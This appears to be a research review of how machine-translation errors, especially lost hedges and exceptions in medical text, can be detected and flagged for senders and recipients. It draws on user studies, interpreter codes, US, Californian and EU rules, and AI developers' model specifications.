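Ki, Duh and Carpuat developed AskQE, which checks translations by comparing answers to questions, and later tested it with people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025). They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants judged whether each of 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review.

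Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds:

- *Highlights* marked suspected errors in the Spanish text.
- *Explanations*, written by Llama 3 (70B), assessed the translation in one or two sentences.
- *Backtranslations* came from Google Translate.
- *Question tables* listed questions about the English text with two answers, one from the original and one from the backtranslation. Colours showed whether the answers matched.

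The table gives percentages. "Right to wrong" is the share of all decisions that participants changed from right to wrong after seeing the help. The researchers call this over-reliance.

| Help | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Right on good translations | Right on bad translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 10.0 | 75.3 | 54.6 |
| Explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 13.3 | 70.9 | 68.1 |
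| Backtranslation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 7.2 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Question table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 7.8 | 84.8 | 68.7 |

The group given the question table had the highest final accuracy, but it was also the most accurate before receiving help. Backtranslation improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6, and their final scores did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports both over highlights, but it does not show that the question table is better than backtranslation, which is much simpler.

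Explanations led participants to correct about as many wrong decisions as backtranslations did (19% of all decisions in each case), but to reverse nearly twice as many right ones. Most of the extra reversals involved good translations that participants had been willing to share. Switching from withholding a bad translation to sharing it is the more dangerous mistake. Participants made it about equally often with highlights, explanations and backtranslations (16 or 17 of 180 decisions on bad translations), and 12 times with question tables.

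Bad translations remained hard to spot. Without help, participants judged 51% of them correctly, which is no better than guessing. Even with the question table, they would have shared almost a third of the bad translations. Participants did not seem to notice how much the kinds of help differed, since they rated explanations, backtranslations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

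Highlights were at a disadvantage in this test because they marked words in a language the participants could not read. Someone who sees a Spanish phrase highlighted in red learns that there may be a problem, but not what it is.

Ki and colleagues also used planted errors. Their good translations were human ones, either unchanged or with a minor change such as a synonym, so they probably read as clean English when translated back. Google's adequate Chinese translations of abbreviated medical notes may have sounded odd when translated back. That could explain why backtranslation improved overall accuracy on the Spanish sentences but not among the doctors.

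### More confidence, but no better translation

In both of those experiments, people could only accept or reject a translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) let participants reword the English and try again. Fifty-two English speakers wrote text for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and a program translated it into Czech or Estonian. Depending on the task, the program also showed a backtranslation, highlights on English words that might have caused errors, suggested rewordings, or a combination of these.

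Backtranslation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but Czech and Estonian speakers did not rate the resulting translations significantly higher. Most translations were already good, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, so some extra confidence may have been justified. But confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), so it was a poor guide to which translations were good.

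The researchers also compared participants' earlier attempts with their final ones. With backtranslation alone, the final translation matched the participant's English more closely (by 0.33 points), but that English matched the original request less closely (by 0.24). The two changes largely cancelled out. A doctor who rewords "possibly an embolism" until the backtranslation looks right could likewise drop "possibly" and end up with an accurate translation of "an embolism".

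Rewording sometimes helped. "I teach my son English" first produced a Czech sentence about the son being an Englishman, and adding the word "language" fixed it. But when a participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date", the Czech then described an identity card that had become obsolete.

Readers also have to compare a backtranslation with the original, which is harder when the text is difficult. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people an English text beside a supposed backtranslation from Chinese. The researchers had in fact prepared two English versions, one easy to read and one that kept more of the content. For simple stories, participants rated the fuller version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02, although the easy version had lost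 a lot of the content.

The participants rated overall quality and did not have to look for losses, and the researchers tested the two versions in separate periods. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will notice a loss just because both texts are in their own language. A doctor comparing two medical sentences is better able to notice one than a tenant comparing two versions of a lease.

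### Professional translators

Translators can read both texts, so if a warning doesn't help them, the language barrier isn't the reason. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professionals to correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights. Others saw highlights based on a quality estimation model, the translation model's own uncertainty, or changes that other translators had agreed on.

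The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as added negations and altered numbers. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators who did not. Yet most said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them distracting. With only three translators for each language and type of highlight, differences between individuals could explain some of the results.

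Highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error. This result probably overstates how well the highlights would catch real mistakes, because the model had not written the planted words and was likely to assign them low probability.

Highlights also changed how much people edited. With highlights, the Italian translators edited more than twice as much text as they did without them, while the Dutch translators edited about a third less. The number of edits would therefore be a poor measure of whether a warning works.

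*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 people with varying knowledge of French saw English translations of spoken French and chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation. A question-answering program then used the finished text to answer a question. Participants earned points if the program answered correctly, but each retranslation reduced the reward.

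| Help | Right answers (%) | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0 | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0 | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because participants often sent back whatever was marked. Whether this is a failure depends on how harmful an unnecessary retranslation is compared with a missed error. In a hospital, a few unnecessary retranslations may be much better than missing a wrong dose. The highlights were probably also better than a hospital could expect, since the program that produced them had access to a correct English version.

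### The people who receive the translation

Researchers have studied recipients less, although recipients bear the consequences. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. One message meant "I stepped on letters and signs" but was translated as "Write letters and signs". The correct picture showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed notes on a wall.

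Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the types of error, not even awkward English that other English speakers had detected. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Their confidence did not vary with the type of error, so a recipient's own doubts are a poor substitute for a warning.

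After losing points to misleading errors, visitors were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those without good Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that many people rely on a translation because they do not know what else to do, not because they are sure it is right. A warning that the translation may contain errors would give such a reader nothing to act on. The reader needs to be told, in a language they can read, which instruction is in doubt and whom to ask.

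A recipient can also misunderstand a translation without suspecting it. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, gave students of translation ChatGPT's Chinese or Spanish version of earthquake instructions, without the English. The original told people not to use a doorway unless they knew it was load-bearing and close by. The Spanish version used "puerta", which usually means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish readers understood that the sentence was about sheltering under a door frame, and others thought it meant not to open a door or walk through one. Of the Chinese readers, 66% understood their version.

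The exception remained in both languages, so a checker that looked only for "unless" would have passed the sentence. The researchers had deliberately filled the text with doubtful phrases. The translations date from October 2024, and by April 2025 ChatGPT was translating the word correctly as a door frame.

The students later received the English text and revised the translation. Only 13% of the Spanish group changed "puerta", even though they could now read both texts. A bilingual colleague who checks a translation may therefore miss a problem, especially if nobody points out the doubtful word.

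Help designed for senders would need changes before recipients could use it. Ki and colleagues point out that a backtranslation into English wouldn't help someone who reads only Spanish, and that explanations would have to be in Spanish. Highlights would help recipients more than senders, because recipients can read the marked words.

### A lost hedge and a wrong drug name

None of these experiments measured how often people notice a lost hedge. Of the ten bad translations in Ki and colleagues' test, six had altered facts, two had omissions, one had an addition and one had a changed intensifier (a word like "very"). The changed intensifier is the closest to a lost hedge, but one example is not enough to show how well any kind of help works.

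The errors that the doctors caught may also have been unusually obvious. A human translator translated the Chinese version of the epilepsy instruction as a diagnosis of "seizure of seizure" with a week of "Clonazepam-am-bridge". A doctor can reject that without comparing the texts closely. But "The scan shows a clot" is fluent and medically plausible, so a doctor could easily approve it without noticing that "possibly" is missing.

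The table lists predictions of what each kind of help will reveal, based on how it works rather than on test results.

| Help for the sender | Wrong drug name | Lost "possibly" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality label | May lower the score, but does not identify the drug | May hardly change the score |
| Highlights on the translation | Can mark the name, which the sender may recognise if the alphabet is the same | Have no missing word to mark |
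| Backtranslation | Usually shows the wrong name | Shows a fluent sentence without the hedge, or restores the hedge by chance |
| Question table | "Which drug?" has two different answers | Reveals the loss only if a question asks about certainty |
| Written explanation | Can name the error | Can name the loss if the model checks for it |

Question tables are the easiest to adapt, because a hospital could add the same few questions to every document: how certain is the diagnosis, by when must the patient act, and what should make the patient stop? For the scan report, the answer to the first question would be "possible" in the original and "certain" in the translation. The sender could see the mismatch without comparing whole sentences.

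Fixed questions would not solve the problem with German "kann", because the answers still depend on how the system translates the word back. That case needs a direct comparison of the German translations of "might" and "can". A test of either method should use translations in which only the hedge, time limit or exception has changed, along with an equal number of faithful ones to measure false alarms.

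### Asking the sender what they meant

Some translation products involve the user before the translation is final. Google Translate offers both feminine and masculine versions of some sentences when the source does not specify gender. DeepL lets users click on a word to see alternatives, and in 2025 it introduced Clarify, which prompts users to clarify ambiguous wording.

A list of alternative translations helps only readers who understand how they differ. An English-speaking doctor choosing between "kann" and "möglicherweise" would need a note in English explaining that the first can mean "can" or "might" and the second means "possibly". Participants could read the rewordings in Zouhar and colleagues' program because they were in English, but the rewordings raised participants' confidence without improving the translations. The program produced them by translating the sentence into 41 other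 languages and back, so they varied the phrasing but didn't identify what was ambiguous.

A direct question suits the sender better. A doctor who has written "hold the kidney medicine" cannot judge the Chinese verb but can immediately answer "Should the patient stop taking it for now, or keep taking it?" The same approach could prevent some losses that come from the target language. The system could ask whether bleeding is a known side effect or only a suspected one, and use "möglicherweise" if the sender says it is suspected.

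Each question takes time, so the system should generate one only when the possible meanings would lead the patient to act differently. It would also have to detect the ambiguity, and a model that interprets "hold" as "keep" with high confidence may never generate a question. None of the experiments described here tested whether such questions prevent harmful translations.

People also judge a product by experimenting with it. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes how users of the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu tried its built-in translation on codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew. They could check the results themselves and were often delighted when the translation worked. The study warns that users may then expect the same performance on ordinary languages they cannot read. A hospital could make better use of this habit by letting staff practise on translations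 with known errors, including some where the only error is a missing "possibly".

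## What laws, professional codes and AI developers' rules require

Professional translators and interpreters have established ways of pointing out lost meaning. A translator who cannot read a stamp on a birth certificate writes "[illegible]" instead of guessing. Translators also put words they have added in square brackets. When a term has no equivalent, they often keep the original and put a short explanation beside it, or a longer one in a footnote. Readers can then see where the problem is and tell that the mark comes from the translator, not the author. A translation of "this drug might cause bleeding" for a German doctor could likewise print the English "might" in brackets after "kann".

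Interpreters work aloud, so they have to interrupt to point out a problem. In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care published standards of practice for medical interpreters in 2005. Interpreters who follow them convey everything that each person says, correct their own mistakes, and alert everyone present to a significant cultural misunderstanding, such as when a doctor prescribes oral medicine to a patient who is fasting for religious reasons. They may also speak up to prevent serious harm, for instance when staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy.

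Court interpreters have less freedom to add anything. The code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, another US body, expects them to keep a speaker's hedges, false starts and repetitions. If they did not hear or understand something, they must ask rather than guess, and if they notice that they made a mistake earlier, they must correct it for the record.

Interruptions are therefore rare and specific. The interpreter speaks up when a misunderstanding is significant or faithful interpreting is impossible, makes clear that the words are the interpreter's own, names the problem, and leaves the doctor and patient to resolve it. Software could easily follow these steps, but matching a good interpreter's attention is much harder. When a good interpreter says nothing, the doctor can assume that someone competent was listening, whereas a translation program may give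 no warning simply because it failed to detect a problem.

### Human review under US law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes. It covers virtually every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2024). The regulation on language is 45 CFR 92.201, and its text is in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online edition of federal rules. Language help must be free, accurate and timely. A hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

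- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Emergency discharge instructions probably meet all three conditions, while an appointment reminder might meet none. This fits with *Introduction to translation technology*, a US government guide, which says that machine translation is accurate for simple, routine text but may be less accurate for more complex language.

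The review clause, introduced by the 2024 rule, was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026. A federal court has struck down provisions of that rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports.

The clause applies to every language and every system. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed it, the department argued that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Later tests no longer support that claim for Spanish, though it is still reasonable for Somali. A single rule for all languages is easy to apply and does not go out of date with each new model. But some patients who read Spanish may wait for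 a reviewer, or leave without written instructions, when the machine translation was good enough.

This requirement also affects how the experiments on senders apply. A US doctor who hands over a critical translation because a quality label or backtranslation looks reassuring has not complied, since neither is a review by a qualified translator. Asking a bilingual colleague may not be enough either. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes HHS's warning that someone who speaks both languages may still not be qualified to interpret.

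In an emergency, the regulation lets an unqualified adult interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. The qualified interpreter then confirms or supplements what the adult conveyed. The clause on machine translation has no such exception. A similar arrangement might suit a patient discharged at three in the morning. The patient would take the machine translation home, and a translator would check it the next day and call if something was wrong.

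The rule does not require anyone to tell the patient about a loss. Ideally, a reviewer who finds "unless bleeding occurs" missing restores it, and the patient never learns it was gone. If the reviewer cannot keep a distinction, as with "kann", any note to the patient is a matter of professional practice. The regulation gives that practice some legal weight for interpreters. According to an article on Mondaq, a qualified interpreter must follow generally accepted principles of interpreter ethics.

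The clause does not cover rewriting within one language. Under this regulation, a hospital could give an English-speaking patient a rewritten finding such as "The scan shows a clot" without any review.

### Notices in California and the European Union

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, does cover English. When a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The invented patient version of the scan report would need both. The patient would learn from the disclaimer that AI wrote the text, but not that it had dropped the word "possibly". The instructions are more useful, because a worried patient could follow them to reach someone who can answer questions.

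The duty does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption relies on reviewers to catch errors. In Bedi and colleagues' test, clinicians working without assistance noticed only about half of the important omissions, so a reviewed message can go out without a disclaimer and with a condition still missing.

The Californian and federal rules also call for different reviewers. A translator can satisfy the federal rule but is not usually a licensed health care provider, so an AI translation that a translator has approved may still need California's disclaimer. A doctor's review of a Chinese leaflet is unlikely to count under either rule if the doctor cannot read Chinese.

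The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50, companies must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect, though patients would not normally see the mark. The marking duty does not apply where a system does not substantially alter the material it receives or its meaning. A translation or simplified report may have changed the meaning, and the article does not set out how to measure such a change.

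Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This could cover an AI-written summary of a climate report or a product recall, but not a private letter to a patient. The article does not require the publisher to report changes in certainty, such as "likely" becoming "will".

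Guidance from health bodies also relies on people to check AI output. In 2024, the European Medicines Agency and the EU's national medicines regulators issued principles asking their staff to check a language model's output critically and report problems. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes leaves the clinician responsible for checking the note. Neither document sets out a form of notice for the patient.

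| Rule or code | Human review | General notice | Notice of a specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 regulation on machine translation | Required for critical or technical text, or when accuracy is essential | Not in this clause | No |
| California's AB 3030 | Optional, but removes the need for a notice | Required without review | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Optional, but removes the need to label published text | Required in some cases | No |
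| US interpreter codes | The interpreter corrects mistakes while working | No | Expected for significant misunderstandings or unclear speech |

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, a model that translates, reformats or otherwise transforms a text should preserve every aspect of the text that nobody asked it to change.

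Under this rule, a model rewriting the scan report for a patient can replace "filling defect" with plainer words, but it cannot turn "possibly an embolism" into "a clot", because nobody asked for more certainty. "May continue" should likewise remain a permission. How the rule applies to summaries is less clear, because someone who asks for three sentences has asked for omissions, and the rule doesn't specify what to omit.

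OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguishes commenting on a text from changing it. In a chat, the model may point out that the text seems to need a correction. If a developer has asked for the translation alone, the model should supply it without comment. In an example about code with a probable bug, the model leaves the bug in place in both settings. It explains the problem below the code in a chat, but says nothing when told to output only the modified code.

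The doctor who typed "low back stain" would therefore get different help from different products. In a chat, the model could translate "stain" and ask whether the doctor meant "strain". In a hospital system that prints translations straight onto a leaflet, it would translate "stain" and add nothing. That is sensible because a comment in the leaflet would confuse the patient, but the developer then has to give the model somewhere else to put a warning, such as a separate field that only staff see.

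OpenAI also tells its models not to lie by omission, which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The exception for bleeding is material, but it is harder to establish that a model withheld it deliberately, because a model may drop a condition without any sign of having considered it. The omission is more clearly deliberate if a fact-by-fact checker reports the missing condition and the model sends the text unchanged. Restoring the condition would satisfy both this rule and an instruction to supply only the translation.

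Under the guidance on uncertainty, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. This test suits safety-critical text well, but the guidance mainly covers the model's own uncertainty, from causes such as outdated knowledge or an unclear request. The doubt in "possibly an embolism" is the radiologist's, so the rule on transforming text protects it better.

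Confusing the two kinds of doubt could cause harm. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, which makes sense for a factual question such as what the capital of Australia is. But a translation or summary is right only if it is faithful to the source text. If the source was less certain, "The scan shows a clot" is wrong even if a repeat scan confirms the clot.

One of OpenAI's examples is close to a translator marking text "[illegible]". A user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug, and it would break the rules by guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen.

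OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganised the guidance around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does could well include admitting that it left a condition out.

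Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example would help with difficult cases such as whether to mention that a summary has dropped the word "small".

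### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic uses a constitution to shape the values of its Claude models in training. In the announcement of the constitution, Anthropic explains that it generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. It wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, speak frankly, and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

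The Decoder quotes a passage that contrasts real information about someone's situation with overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability or of overwhelming the person. For the scan report, this weighs equally against adding a standard disclaimer to every sentence and against leaving out "artefact cannot be excluded" to spare the patient a complication.

Judgement suits this problem because the same omission can be harmless in a leaflet and serious in a handover note, and a fixed rule would have to list such cases in advance. However, it is harder for a hospital to test a model's judgement than to test whether it changed a modal verb. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but keeps them for a few especially dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons. It also has some specialised models that its constitution does not fully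 fit, so a hospital should ask which kind it is buying.

Both companies describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match it. OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its *Model Spec*. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

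These scores are weak evidence about lost hedges. Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average, most of them simple everyday requests, and the overall figure gives a clause about tone as much weight as one about accuracy. The grader is also one of the models under test. Belem and colleagues' results are more informative, because the models they tested often changed the certainty of sentences they were asked only to paraphrase. A test of the transformation rule would need many pairs of texts that differ only in a hedge, a time limit or an exception.

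### Why laws prefer general notices

A general notice needs no detector, costs almost nothing, and can be identical on every document. An inspector can enforce it by checking that it is there. Unlike a specific notice, it also covers losses that no detector has found.

A duty to report specific losses would be much harder to enforce. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to compare the source text with the output, decide that something important was missing, and show that the hospital should have noticed. Hospitals could not rely on detectors to meet a strict duty, because even fact-by-fact checkers miss many omissions. If a law punished every unreported loss, hospitals would have a reason to flag everything, and their warnings would soon be longer but no more useful to readers than a general disclaimer.

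General notices can also overwhelm people, a problem US officials have described in a related setting. An earlier Section 1557 rule required insurers and others to send notices about language help. During the first Trump administration, HHS proposed dropping the notices, arguing that the extra paper caused "cognitive overload" and reduced people's ability to process information. KFF Health News' *Non-English Speakers Face Health Setback If Trump Loosens Language Rules* reports that the proposal cited enrollees who had become less inclined to open their mail. This evidence came from complaints, not a controlled study, and the notices offered help rather than warning about errors. Still, a notice sent to everyone is irrelevant to most of its readers, as is a disclaimer on an accurate summary.

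A patient who reads a specific notice, such as "This summary leaves out when to stop taking apixaban," knows to check the report or call to ask. The most useful part of the general notice, at least in California, is that it includes a way to reach someone who can answer.

The two could work together without a law that assumes perfect detection. A regulator could require hospitals to run a check on critical documents, keep the results, and correct or disclose any important loss it found. An inspector could then compare the check's log with what the patient received. The rule would have to require the check itself, because hospitals that had to disclose only known losses could avoid disclosure by not looking for them. None of the US, Californian or EU provisions described here contains such a rule.

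### Reporting errors after the fact

Some losses will reach patients under any of these rules, and existing reporting channels cover only some of them. In the United States, clinicians and patients can report problems with medical devices, including software that counts as a device, through the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch programme. The Yellow Card scheme has a similar role in the United Kingdom. A general chatbot or translation app often falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, even when a doctor uses it for discharge instructions. A patient in the United States who did not get adequate language help can complain to the civil rights office at the Department of Health and Human Services, but the complaint is about the hospital and may never reach the company that built the model.

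The people most affected by an omission are the least likely to report it. A patient who reads "keep taking apixaban" in a leaflet in fluent Somali has no reason to suspect that an exception is missing. If the patient later bleeds, staff may record a complication of the drug and never check the leaflet. Reporting therefore depends on hospitals comparing source texts with outputs after something goes wrong, which they can do only if they have kept both. A useful report would include the two texts, the model and its version, the instructions it received, and whether anyone reviewed the result. The missing words should have their own field, because a category such as "translation error" would not distinguish a lost "unless" from a spelling mistake.
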